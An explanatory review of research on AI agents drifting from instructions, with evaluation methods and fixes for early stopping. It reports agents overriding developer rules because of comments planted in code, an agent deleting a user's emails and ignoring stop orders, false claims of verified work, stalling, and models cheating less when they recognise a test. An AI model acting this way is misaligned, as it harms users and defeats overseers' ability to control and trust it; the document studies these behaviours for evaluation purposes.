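Some instructions ask a model to act against values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would keep following such instructions. One rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. Another required it to write service passwords directly into test code, and a third required it to skip a repeated security check to save time. Each rule also had an opposite version that favoured privacy or security.

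An agent then handled twelve requests in random order, with ten runs for each combination of model and rule. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal penalties. This pressure came from files the agent was working on, not from a user.

GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule against anonymising records when the code contained no comments urging it to, but with them it broke the rule nearly every time. Under the rule to skip the security check, its violations rose from none at the first request to 100% by the ninth. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way on privacy and passwords, though it rarely broke a rule without pressure. The models mostly kept to rules that favoured security, even when comments urged them not to. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted away from a privacy rule and openly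 told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

Saebo and colleagues identify three factors associated with drift: whether the rule conflicts with a value the model holds strongly, whether the environment contains arguments against the rule, and how much context has accumulated. The evidence is strongest for the first two because the researchers varied them directly. The effect of context is hard to isolate because each new request also brought new comments, so pressure increased as the context grew.

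In the runs without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the password rule more often as the runs went on. A judge model looked for deliberate violations and found none, which suggests that the agents failed to apply the rule rather than deciding to break it.

Some of this behaviour may be desirable, since many developers would be glad if an agent refused to put passwords in source code. But under OpenAI's Model Spec, a comment in a file has no authority to override the developer. The agent should report the conflict, because if it quietly ignores its instructions, the developer won't know about the disagreement. Anyone who can edit the code could also exploit this weakness by inventing a security concern to steer the agent away from a legitimate rule.

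These findings are only loosely relevant to an instruction such as "continue without asking", because all the rules in this experiment concerned privacy or security, and Saebo and colleagues caution that results may differ for other kinds of rules. A model trained to be careful might still treat that instruction as opposed to its values and return to asking questions.

### Outdated instructions

Agents can also keep following an instruction after it is out of date. Teams often write a file of coding conventions for their agents and then change the code without updating the file. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with this problem. For example, a file might contain an instruction to report messages with "print" while every existing module used a logging tool.

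Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice. The feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. The agents followed the file in 90% of 720 choices and the code in 4%. Each convention was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's tendency toward one style couldn't explain the result.

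Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the outdated file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the changes broke the project's existing tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to models ranking the two sources differently. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code priority, 91% of choices followed the code. Because that sentence also specified the exact disagreement and how to settle it, the experiment can't separate the effect of its rank from that of its clarity.

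Claude Code's behaviour resembles the gap Kruthof found, since in both cases the model expressed the relevant fact but acted contrary to it. But Claude Code was obeying its instructions, and it told the user about the conflict. Its behaviour also isn't drift, because each run was a single unattended task with no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

The result seems to contradict that of Saebo and colleagues, whose agents gave way to comments in the code. The results probably differ because Saebo and colleagues used comments in favor of privacy and security, while most of Xu and Wu's conflicts were about style. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to handle money or configuration, where a wrong convention can do more harm than a poor style choice. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different models.

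### Drift that levels off

It is tempting to assume that drift keeps growing until the instruction has no effect. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, in *Drift No More?*, found otherwise. They had three small open models play customers in airline and retail conversations, and also gave them a rewriting task in which later requests increasingly conflicted with the original rules. At each turn, they compared the model's predictions for the next token with those of GPT-4.1:

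D(*t*) = KL divergence between the model's predictions and GPT-4.1's at turn *t*

KL divergence is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and increases the more they differ. In conversations of about eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a roughly constant level for each model. Restating the goal during the customer conversations lowered that level, from about 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

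The researchers explain the plateau with a restoring force that pulls a model back when it has strayed. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

D(*t* + 1) − D(*t*) = a + b × D(*t*)

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall after a high value and rise after a low one, and it settles at −a/b, where the change is zero. The reported values of b were negative, and the correlations between a turn's divergence and the change that followed were below −0.7.

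But random noise would produce similar numbers. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, a high draw would usually precede a lower one, and the correlation would be about −0.7 even if nothing pulled divergence back. The data support the claim that drift stopped growing in these conversations, but they don't show that anything was correcting it.

Divergence can also level off at a high value. In the rewriting task, Llama-3.1-70B levelled off at about 15, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself. Because the measure is distance from another model, it can also rise when a model words things differently without breaking any rule.

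Kruthof measured adherence directly and found a similar pattern. Under pressure, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that fell short of full adherence rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. McMillan's early decline and the long coding sessions in *ContextEcho* also fit this pattern, but GPT-5 mini's steady climb to 100% in Saebo and colleagues' experiment does not. Drift often levels off in these studies, but developers can't count on that, and by then an agent may already be breaking the rule most of the time.

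### Summaries that drop a rule

In all of these experiments, the model could still read the instruction, but in a long job the instruction may no longer be there. When the history grows too long, many harnesses compact it by pausing the agent, having a model write a summary, and replacing the original messages with that summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) lists Codex among the agents that do this, as well as OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run on the user's computer.

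If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent can't follow it, however reliable the model is. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) followed three rules through repeated compactions. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If each compaction dropped a third of the remaining rules, the number left after ten would be

3 × (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.05

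In fact about one survived. Rules that survive the first summary are evidently much more likely to survive later ones, perhaps because they are easy to recognise as rules, or because each new summary copies the previous one.

In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. For example, an agent that loses "continue without asking me" may return to its default and start asking questions, while one that loses "ask before you edit" may edit without asking. The models' task scores barely changed, so a developer who looks only at finished work would miss the loss.

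*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports even larger losses. Summaries retained at most 28.6% of a set of naturally occurring constraints from coding work. The study also gives an example of how the loss stays hidden. A user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and tells the agent not to act until told to. The summary omits the second part and describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user then tells the agent to continue, meaning that it should suggest more emails, it deletes ten.

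Summaries can also add steps that the user didn't request. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a user asks the agent to send a friend some film titles that the friend requested. The summary gives the next step as sending the whole list the agent has found, so the agent also sends titles the friend didn't ask for. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish a plan that the summarising model added from a fact the agent had established earlier.

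*Governance Decay* distinguishes this kind of loss from diluted attention. A recall probe like Kruthof's can test the difference in practice. The probe should fail if the rule is missing from the input, in which case the model could not have followed it. If the rule is present and the model can recite it, compaction isn't the cause.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In a widely reported case from February 2026, a summary appears to have dropped a rule in ordinary use. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. The same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman's *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026).

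In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This would explain why the agent behaved differently with the two inboxes, since a small one might never fill the context window. This is her own diagnosis, and no copy of the summary has been published to confirm it.

Yue also wasn't sure it was the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. If so, the agent may still have had an instruction to act in its files after it lost the instruction to wait, which was in the conversation.

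The agent later admitted that it had violated her instructions, and it saved a rule to get approval before acting. This doesn't show whether it still had the original instruction, because it could equally have taken the rule from her complaint.

Compaction can't explain everything that happened. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent what it is doing, tells it "Do not do that", and then twice tells it to stop, all within about three minutes. The agent keeps running commands throughout. These were new messages, so a summary of the earlier conversation couldn't have removed them. The screenshot is consistent with the harness holding them back until the agent finished its turn, and also with the model reading them and carrying on.

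## How evaluators measure these behaviours

Yue's screenshots show an agent continuing to run after three orders to stop. One inbox isn't enough to show how often that happens, or whether an annoyed user makes it more likely. To measure this, an evaluator needs many conversations that differ only in the pressure the user applies, and a way to score them that doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

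### Messages, tool calls and results

A scorer has to compare the agent's messages with its tool calls, and both with the state of the files or accounts it worked on. A message can misreport what the agent did, and a well-formed call can edit the wrong file. The final state shows whether the work got done, but not how often the user had to prompt the agent. For example, an agent that fixes a leap-year bug in a date function at once can leave the same code as one that has to be told "continue" five times.

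A program can do the first part of the scoring. It picks out every turn that ended with the task unfinished, then sets aside those that the harness cut off at a cap. The remaining turns include early stops, necessary questions and justified refusals, and a person or a judge model has to read the last message to tell them apart. Matching a promise to a tool call also takes judgement. "I'll run the tests" matches a call to a script that happens to run them, but not a call that only lists the test files.

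### Five rates

The table gives one workable set of definitions.

| Rate | What the scorer counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Announced actions | Turns that end on a promised action with no matching tool call | Turns that began with authorised work to do |
| Needless questions | Turns that end on a question whose answer the agent had, could look up or did not need | Turns that began with authorised work to do |
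| Repeated questions | Turns that end on a question the user has already answered | Turns that follow at least one answer from the user |
| Permission requests for authorised work | Turns that end on a request to approve a step the instructions already covered | Turns that began with authorised work to do |
| Completion without a nudge | Tasks the agent finished without a message such as "continue" | Tasks the agent was able and allowed to finish |

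A nudge is a user message that gives the agent no information or approval it needed, so an answer to a necessary question doesn't count. A menu of options counts as a needless question unless the choice matters to the user. Every repeated question is also needless, so an evaluator shouldn't add the rates of repeated and needless questions.

The measured rate can depend heavily on whether evaluators count turns or conversations. Suppose an agent completes nine tasks in one turn each, but on the tenth it ends ten turns by promising to act and only acts in the eleventh. Ten of its 20 turns ended in an empty promise, a rate of 50% per turn, but only one of its ten conversations contained any, a rate of 10%. The per-turn rate reflects how much one user was affected, while the per-conversation rate reflects how many users had the problem.

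### Tasks where the agent should ask

An agent that never asked anything would score perfectly on three of these rates, so the test needs tasks where asking is correct, either because only the user knows a fact or because the instructions require approval. A good way to build them is to write a complete task, then pair it with a copy that lacks one necessary fact, so that the agent can't tell the two apart by their style.

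Suppose a test has 100 complete tasks and 100 copies of them, each with a fact missing. An agent that never asks questions behaves correctly on all of the complete tasks and none of the incomplete ones, so it averages 50%. An agent that always asks also averages 50%, because it behaves correctly only on the incomplete tasks. An agent that asks in 10 of the complete tasks and 80 of the incomplete ones scores (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%. The scorer should give credit only for questions about the missing fact, since an irrelevant question about file names would otherwise receive the same credit.

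### A pressure test, step by step

The evaluator first fixes the model version, the harness, the tools and the system prompt, so that only the user pressure varies. The instruction has to be explicit, for example "finish what the user requests without checking in, but ask before deleting anything". For each task, the evaluator writes down in advance which steps are authorised and which questions are warranted. Deciding this after reading the agent's reply would make it too easy to excuse a plausible question.

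Evaluators can simulate the user with a fixed script or a language model. A fixed script keeps the wording identical but can't handle unexpected questions. A language model can answer them, but it may also leak hints or change its requests when it acts annoyed. As a compromise, the model can answer factual questions from a fixed sheet while a program adds the pressure from a list of prepared lines. The neutral and pressured users then supply the same facts, but the neutral user writes "Now do the export" and the pressured user writes "Now do the export. This is taking forever."

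The timing of the user's complaints matters as much as their wording. If the user complains only when the agent stalls, complaints will be concentrated in conversations that were already going badly. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the job into, say, four requests and adding a complaint to the last three regardless of what the agent has done. Without the split, agents that finish everything in one turn would never face pressure.

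Each run should start from a fresh copy of the files. The record needs to include every message, tool call and result, any summary the harness generated, and the reason each turn ended. The evaluator can also ask a recall question in a copy of the conversation, as Kruthof did, to tell whether the agent lost the instruction or still had it but didn't follow it.

Then a program runs the checks that can be automated, and the judge labels the remaining turns as promises, questions, menus, permission requests or refusals. The judge should receive the list of authorised steps but not the user's complaint, which would reveal the condition. Finally, the evaluator compares the conditions on one rate chosen beforehand. Testing all five rates on four models would take 20 comparisons, and at the usual 95% standard about one would look significant even if pressure had no effect.

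### Twelve stops against thirty

Suppose such a test, with invented numbers, produces at least one early stop in 12 of 200 neutral conversations and in 30 of 200 separate conversations under pressure. The rates are 6% and 15%:

difference = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09

standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.030

95% interval = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.030 ≈ 0.03 to 0.15

Pressure raised early stopping by 9 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 15. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be small or large.

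The calculation treats all 400 conversations as independent. They wouldn't be if each condition consisted of ten tasks run 20 times each, because stops are more likely in some tasks than in others. If runs of the same task had a correlation of just 0.1, and the two conditions used different tasks, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval would then run from about −1 to 19 points and no longer exclude zero. For the same number of conversations, using more tasks with fewer repeats of each would give a more precise estimate.

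Detecting rare faults requires much larger tests. An evaluator would need about 1,100 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. An agent that never stops early in 200 conversations could still plausibly have a true early-stop rate of up to about 1.5%. When a developer describes a fault as "rare", failing to find it in a modest test is weak evidence that it is gone.

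### Correcting for the judge

The judge that labelled those conversations also makes mistakes. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the conversations with a real early stop, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of those without one. The rate it reports is

observed = 0.90 × true + 0.05 × (1 − true)

which rearranges to

true = (observed − 0.05) / 0.85

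The neutral rate falls from 6% to (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 1%, and the pressed rate from 15% to (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 12%. In the neutral condition, about ten of the twelve flagged conversations were false alarms. When a fault is rare, most conversations are clean, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real finds.

The difference between the conditions rises only slightly, from 9 points to about 11, with an interval of roughly 4 to 18. The ratio rises much more, from two and a half times as many early stops under pressure to ten times as many, but the higher figure depends mostly on the estimate of the judge's specificity.

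That estimate is uncertain. If people checked 200 clean conversations and found that the judge had wrongly flagged ten, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, which would put the true neutral rate anywhere from zero to about 4%.

A worse problem arises if the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other. Shim and colleagues found that agents apologise more to impatient users, and a judge might misclassify "Sorry for the delay, the fix is in" as a stall. If it wrongly flagged 14% of the clean conversations under pressure, instead of 5%, those errors would produce the 9-point gap even if pressure had no effect. The people checking the judge therefore need to label a sample from each condition separately.

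Judges in published work can be at least this unreliable, as the wide disagreement between Kruthof's two judges shows. The best remedy is to give the judge less to decide. If a program checks whether a file changed, the judge only has to classify the last message. Adding a second judge from another developer also helps, though both models can miss the same errors.

### Customer service with written rules

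τ-bench and its successors are the best-known tests of rule-following with a simulated user. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer from a written scenario, and the agent has to draw out the facts, obtain any authorisation it needs, use its tools and follow the company's policy. According to *τ-bench* (2024), earlier agent benchmarks put everything the agent needed into a single opening message, while dialogue tests replayed conversations collected in advance.

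The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks, such as changing or returning an order, and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation*, an agent passes only if the database ends up exactly as the single correct solution requires and the agent's replies contain the necessary information, which a program checks by searching for fixed strings. τ²-bench adds telecom support. *MUA-RL* (2025), a study on training agents to use tools in conversation, notes that the telecom customer can also call tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own.

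Agents already score fairly high on these benchmarks. They succeeded in about 82% of the τ²-bench runs that Advani examined, which used models up to about GPT-5.2. The capability chapters of Anthropic's 2026 reports on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have no section on these benchmarks, probably because they no longer distinguish the strongest models well.

A high τ-bench score is weak evidence that an agent avoids early stopping. If the agent writes "Shall I go ahead?" and the simulated customer agrees, the database ends up in the same state as if the agent had acted at once. Many of those questions are correct, because the shop's policy requires confirmation for exchanges and returns. τ-bench therefore mostly tests an agent that has to ask before it acts, whereas the agent in the leap-year exchange was told not to ask. An evaluator could still use τ-bench's saved trajectories to count the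 turns that ended on a needless question, if the policy for each step is clear.

A test that checks for a single correct end state can also fail a good solution. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic on an airline task where the agent had to refuse a change to a basic economy booking to pass the benchmark, because the airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets. Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. Anthropic calls this legitimate, and it seems to follow the written policy. An airline that meant to make cheap tickets unchangeable might disagree, and comparing the final database with the expected one can't determine whether the solution was acceptable.

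### Conversations that last as long as the user's patience

A benchmark with a fixed number of turns gets easier as models improve and does not account for the user's experience. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues), presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), describes a framework that keeps generating new turns. One model writes each request as a user moving between topics would, while a three-layer system tracks the conversation. The test ends only when the simulated user's patience runs out. The resulting benchmark, EvolIF, covers 12 groups of constraints.

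GPT-5 had the highest stability score, at 66.4%, which was 5.59% ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are about a year old or more, so the ranking is out of date. The more lasting results are that the gaps between models became clearer as conversations grew deeper, and that models had trouble recovering from a failure.

Ending a conversation when the user runs out of patience magnifies small differences between models, which makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a user leaves after three failures in a row and each turn's outcome is independent. A model that fails 50% of its turns would last 14 turns on average, while one that fails 30% would last about 51. However, only conversations that went well enough reach the late turns, so a model's failure rate at turn 40 isn't directly comparable with its rate at turn 4.

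Jia and colleagues measure how well models follow instructions in dialogue. Their test includes no files or accounts, so evaluators cannot check whether a model did what it promised. Users in their test leave when they run out of patience, whereas the user in a pressure test stays and complains. A useful test would combine the two approaches by giving an agent real tools and a stream of new requests, and recording how many nudges each request needed.

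### What Anthropic's system cards measure

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a large automated audit. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote about 1,450 scenarios, and two investigator models each ran every scenario on the model under test, for a total of about 2,900 sessions. A judge model then scored each session from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures.

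An investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions, the tested model works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes through Claude Code. Some sessions begin from a copy of an actual session by Anthropic's staff. This makes the audit much broader than τ-bench but also much less controlled. Two models don't receive the same messages, because the investigator reacts to what each one does.

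Several scales bear on following instructions:

- *Ignoring explicit constraints* covers limits that the operator or user set out in the prompt.
- *Reckless tool-use* covers consequential actions beyond the request that may be hard to reverse.
- *False completion claims* covers saying that a task is complete or verified when it isn't.
- *Failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior* covers leaving out what the model did wrong earlier in the session.

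Mythos 5 ignored constraints about as much as the earlier models Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and was slightly more reckless with tools than either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore constraints or falsely claim completion. The July card for Opus 5 also contains a behavioural audit, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists one in the November card for 5.2.

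These scores can't be read as rates. Anthropic warns that they depend on the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models, and each score combines how often a behaviour occurred with how severe it was. A model could average 1.3 on one scale because about 3% of sessions scored 10 or because 30% scored 2, with all the others at 1. That difference matters to a developer deciding whether to leave an agent unattended overnight.

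Anthropic checked whether the choice of investigator mattered and found no case where swapping the two investigators reversed a significant difference between models. This is reassuring about the simulated side of the audit, but Mythos Preview was the judge in both cases, so the check doesn't show how often the judge was wrong.

The published scales for uncooperative behaviour are over-refusal, ignored constraints and reckless tool use. An agent that promises to act and then stops would not change its score on any of them, unless its prompt had explicitly told it to carry on. Pilot users of Mythos 5 complained of "laziness" and said the model stopped complex tasks before finishing them, for unclear reasons. Anthropic notes that not all of the pilot feedback agreed with its measurements. If the two disagreed on early stopping, the simplest explanation would be that the audit wasn't designed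 to count it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section for developers who find that "a turn ends before the work is done".

The Fable 5 card also contains a rarer kind of evidence, a sample of 886 everyday uses by Anthropic staff. Claude searched the transcripts for mistakes that were clearly a problem or that a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped them. In 16 of the 886 uses (1.8%), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of those 16, it told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end" without running it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it. In four of the 886 (0.5%), the model ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step.

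These are real tasks with a known total, so they are more useful than the audit scores for judging how often these behaviours occur. But a classifier with a specificity of 99% would produce about nine false alarms in 886 transcripts, more than the total number of cases classed as ignored instructions. The search was for glaring mistakes, so it would also have missed many small ones, such as a single unnecessary "Shall I continue?" The figures suggest only that flagrant failures are uncommon in this setting.

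Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In some cases where the model stopped a task early, this activity represented the reason as fatigue or a limited token budget, but the model mentioned neither to the user. A scorer using only the trajectory could record that the model stopped early but could not determine why.

### Simulated users who are too easy

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which language models told to play users are predictable, cooperative and tidy in their writing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with people directly. The study kept τ-bench's agent and scoring fixed and replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks. The 31 simulators tested cooperated more than the people did and pushed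 back less.

A simulated user that always answers "Yes, please go ahead" probably makes agents look less prone to early stopping than they are, because it keeps a hesitant agent moving when a real person might not be there to reply. Such a user also applies very little pressure by default, so an evaluator has to add it deliberately.

*Lost in Simulation* reports that an agent's success rate can shift by up to 9 percentage points when a different model simulates the user. This shift is as large as the effect of pressure in the worked example. Anyone who compares a neutral score from one study with a pressed score from another could therefore mistake a change of simulator for an effect of pressure.

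Running both conditions with the same simulator removes much of this problem, since an overly polite user is overly polite in both. An agent may still react differently to simulated anger than to a real customer's, so evaluators can take the complaints from logs of real sessions and repeat a small part of the test with people. If the gap between the conditions is similar with people, the results of the larger simulated test are much more believable.

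### Models that recognise a test

Some models can also tell that they are being evaluated. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of hard web searches while working on it and decrypted the answers.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to an agent task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. It cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a fall that large means that Fable 5.2's test scores could be quite different from its behaviour in ordinary use.

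Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions, and 2026 work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle to solve. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a fault is more common in real use than in tests.

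In a finding closer to early stopping, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about how a grader would mark it, which made it emphasise in words how it was complying with instructions. A judge that reads only the messages would be the most easily swayed by this, which is another reason to check tool calls and results.

Anthropic's main reply has been to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see how its behaviour changes. Mythos 5's behaviour did not change dramatically, so test recognition was probably not hiding serious faults in the situations Anthropic tried. The reply is weaker for the latest model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. The card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal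 readouts linked such recognition to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

In a pressure test, an agent's recognising that it is being tested distorts the results least if it happens equally often with neutral and pressed users. It may well happen more often with pressed users, because a user who complains on schedule three times in a row looks more artificial than one who just states the next request. An evaluator could check this by adding a line like peralice's to half of the conversations in each condition. If the gap between the two conditions stays the same with and without the line, recognition probably isn't causing it. Sampling real sessions avoids most of the problem, but the evaluator can't control when and why users complain.

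## Prompts and software that keep an agent working

Developers try to prevent early stopping by adding instructions about when the model may end a turn, and by changing the harness so that a message without a tool call doesn't always end it. Instructions are easy to add, but the model can ignore them, whereas a check in the harness runs every time. The check can also prolong a turn that ought to end.

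### Instructions about when to stop

For long unattended jobs, Anthropic offers two additions to Fable 5.1's system prompt. The first begins by telling the model that it is working autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions mid-task, so asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. Anthropic says this opening produces much of the effect and that developers should keep its wording unchanged.

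The opening discourages questions without forbidding them, by stating that a question now has a much greater downside than usual. Anthropic doesn't explain why this works, but one guess is that the model can apply that reason to cases the prompt doesn't list. This would fit the general advice in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* to give Claude the reason for an instruction, because Claude can generalise from the explanation.

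The prompt then defines when to pause, mainly before destructive actions and real changes of scope. A developer whose product needs other confirmations can list them after the opening. The list can be short, since Anthropic found no need to name every case for Fable 5. A single sentence covers irreversible actions, changes of scope and input that only the user can provide. In those cases the model should ask its question and end the turn, "rather than ending on a promise".

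An agent should also keep working when details are unclear. OpenAI tells GPT-6.2 to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. In its second addition, Anthropic tells the model to raise a problem with the task in a sentence or two, then keep building under stated assumptions. If one part is blocked, the model should finish the others and say exactly what it left out.

In the last instruction, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to reread its final paragraph just before ending its turn. If that paragraph contains a promise, a question or a plan instead of finished work, the model should call its tools and do the work immediately. Anthropic expanded this instruction from a shorter version for Fable 5, adding that the model should retry after errors, gather missing information itself, and not stop because the session is long.

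OpenAI's list of endings to avoid is very similar, and includes suggested next steps, plans, requests for routine decisions, and instructions for a task the agent could do itself. OpenAI relies more on defining when work is finished, and doesn't tell the model that the user is absent. The model should account for every part of the request and verify the result before it ends the turn. OpenAI adds that higher reasoning effort can help the model persist through those final checks.

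The reported effects are few and vague. Anthropic says that the first addition alone "keeps most of the effect" of the two together, which could mean a fall from 10% of turns to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI doesn't report how well its GPT-6.2 prompts work. A developer could measure the effect by running the same tasks with no addition, the opening alone, the first addition, and both additions.

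Anthropic's newest models still need some of this help. Anthropic lists finishing long tasks, approvals and "caution that builds up" among the topics of its guide to Fable 5.2. The last topic sounds like models drifting toward hesitation over a session, though a heading is weak evidence. The guide to Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, covers early stopping in long agent prompts.

Sometimes the simplest fix is to reword the request. If a user asks Anthropic's models "can you suggest some changes", they sometimes take the request literally and suggest changes without making them. If the user writes "Change this function to improve its performance", they edit the function. Developers can also use the system prompt to tell the model to implement changes unless told otherwise, or to make them only when asked.

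Anthropic recommends keeping a project's instruction file short in Claude Code, because the model ignores rules that get lost in a long one. McMillan's experiment with file length is evidence against this, although it tested only one trivial rule. Anthropic also suggests that the file's wording may be ambiguous if the agent asks questions the file already answers. That advice has somewhat better support, since a clearer prompt helped GPT-5-mini in Menon and colleagues' trading test.

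In *Claude Code Stop Hooks as Behavioral Gates*, the practitioner hexisteme (2026) is more pessimistic about prompts. Hexisteme thinks trained habits, such as listing options instead of committing to one, usually override an instruction, especially under pressure. Anthropic's claim that a single opening accounts for much of the effect suggests that this is too strong, but neither gives rates.

### Labels for updates and final answers

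An agent may write several messages in one turn, and without a label, a progress update looks the same as a finished answer in the conversation history. OpenAI's API therefore gives each of the model's messages a "phase" label of "commentary" or "final_answer". OpenAI has offered the label for its general models since GPT-5.4.

The API keeps the labels if a developer continues a conversation by pointing to the previous response. Some harnesses instead store the messages and resend the whole history each time, and they lose the labels if they save only the text. OpenAI tells developers of these harnesses to return every label unchanged and never to put one on a user's message. Keeping the labels matters most when a turn contains preambles, repeated tool calls, or a final answer that follows earlier updates.

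OpenAI warned that GPT-5.3-Codex performs significantly worse when a harness drops the labels, but its GPT-5.5 guide doesn't describe the consequences of dropping them. A likely reason for the decline is that, without the labels, "I'll check the tests first" looks like a complete answer, and the model imitates it by ending later turns after one sentence.

A harness could also use the label to detect a stall. If the model marks the last message of a turn as commentary, the label indicates that it stopped partway, and the harness can call it again. This check would miss any promise to continue that the model marks as final.

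### Messages and questions that don't end the turn

In the usual loop, an agent can message the user only by attaching text to a tool call or ending its turn. For long unattended jobs, Anthropic suggests giving the agent a "send_to_user" tool. The agent calls it with a message, the harness displays the message and returns a simple acknowledgement, and the loop continues because the agent's reply contained a tool call.

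The tool is meant for text that the user must see word for word, such as a draft or the answer to a question the user asks during a job. Fable 5 rarely calls it unless the system prompt includes instructions on when to use it. Anthropic warns against using it for routine narration.

Sometimes the agent is writing updates but the product doesn't show them. Anthropic's API returns Fable 5.1's short notes between tool calls in blocks that are empty by default, so the user sees nothing for minutes unless the developer changes a setting. The user may well start complaining to an agent that is working normally.

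OpenAI's "request_user_input_async" tool lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and keep working while it waits for an answer. Anthropic instead tells Fable 5.1 to do all the work that doesn't depend on the answer before it asks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has 40 minutes of independent work and 20 minutes that depend on an answer, and that the user replies 30 minutes after any question:

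stop and ask first: 30 + 40 + 20 = 90 minutes

work first, then ask: 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 minutes

ask and keep working: 40 + 20 = 60 minutes

An agent that works before asking the user its question doesn't finish any sooner, but two-thirds of the job is done if the user never replies. If the agent asks while it keeps working, it avoids the wait entirely, because the answer arrives before the agent needs it.

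Where none of this is available, the harness can at least reduce the time lost to a stall. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code can run a notification script about 60 seconds after the agent finishes responding if the user hasn't typed anything. The agent still stops, but the user may find out in about a minute rather than the next morning.

### Checks before a turn can end

According to Anthropic, "Claude stops when the work looks done." If the agent has no test to run, the user has to notice each mistake. Developers can address this with a check that clearly passes or fails, such as a test suite or a comparison with expected output, and they can enforce it more or less strictly.

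The simplest way to keep an agent working is a line in the prompt that asks it to run a check and keep going until the check passes. Anthropic's Claude Code has a stronger method, the "/goal" command, which lets the user set a completion condition. Whenever the agent would hand back control, a model judges whether the condition holds, and if it doesn't, Claude Code starts the agent again. Claude Code clears the goal when the condition is met, when the model judges it impossible, or when the agent hits an error that the user has to fix.

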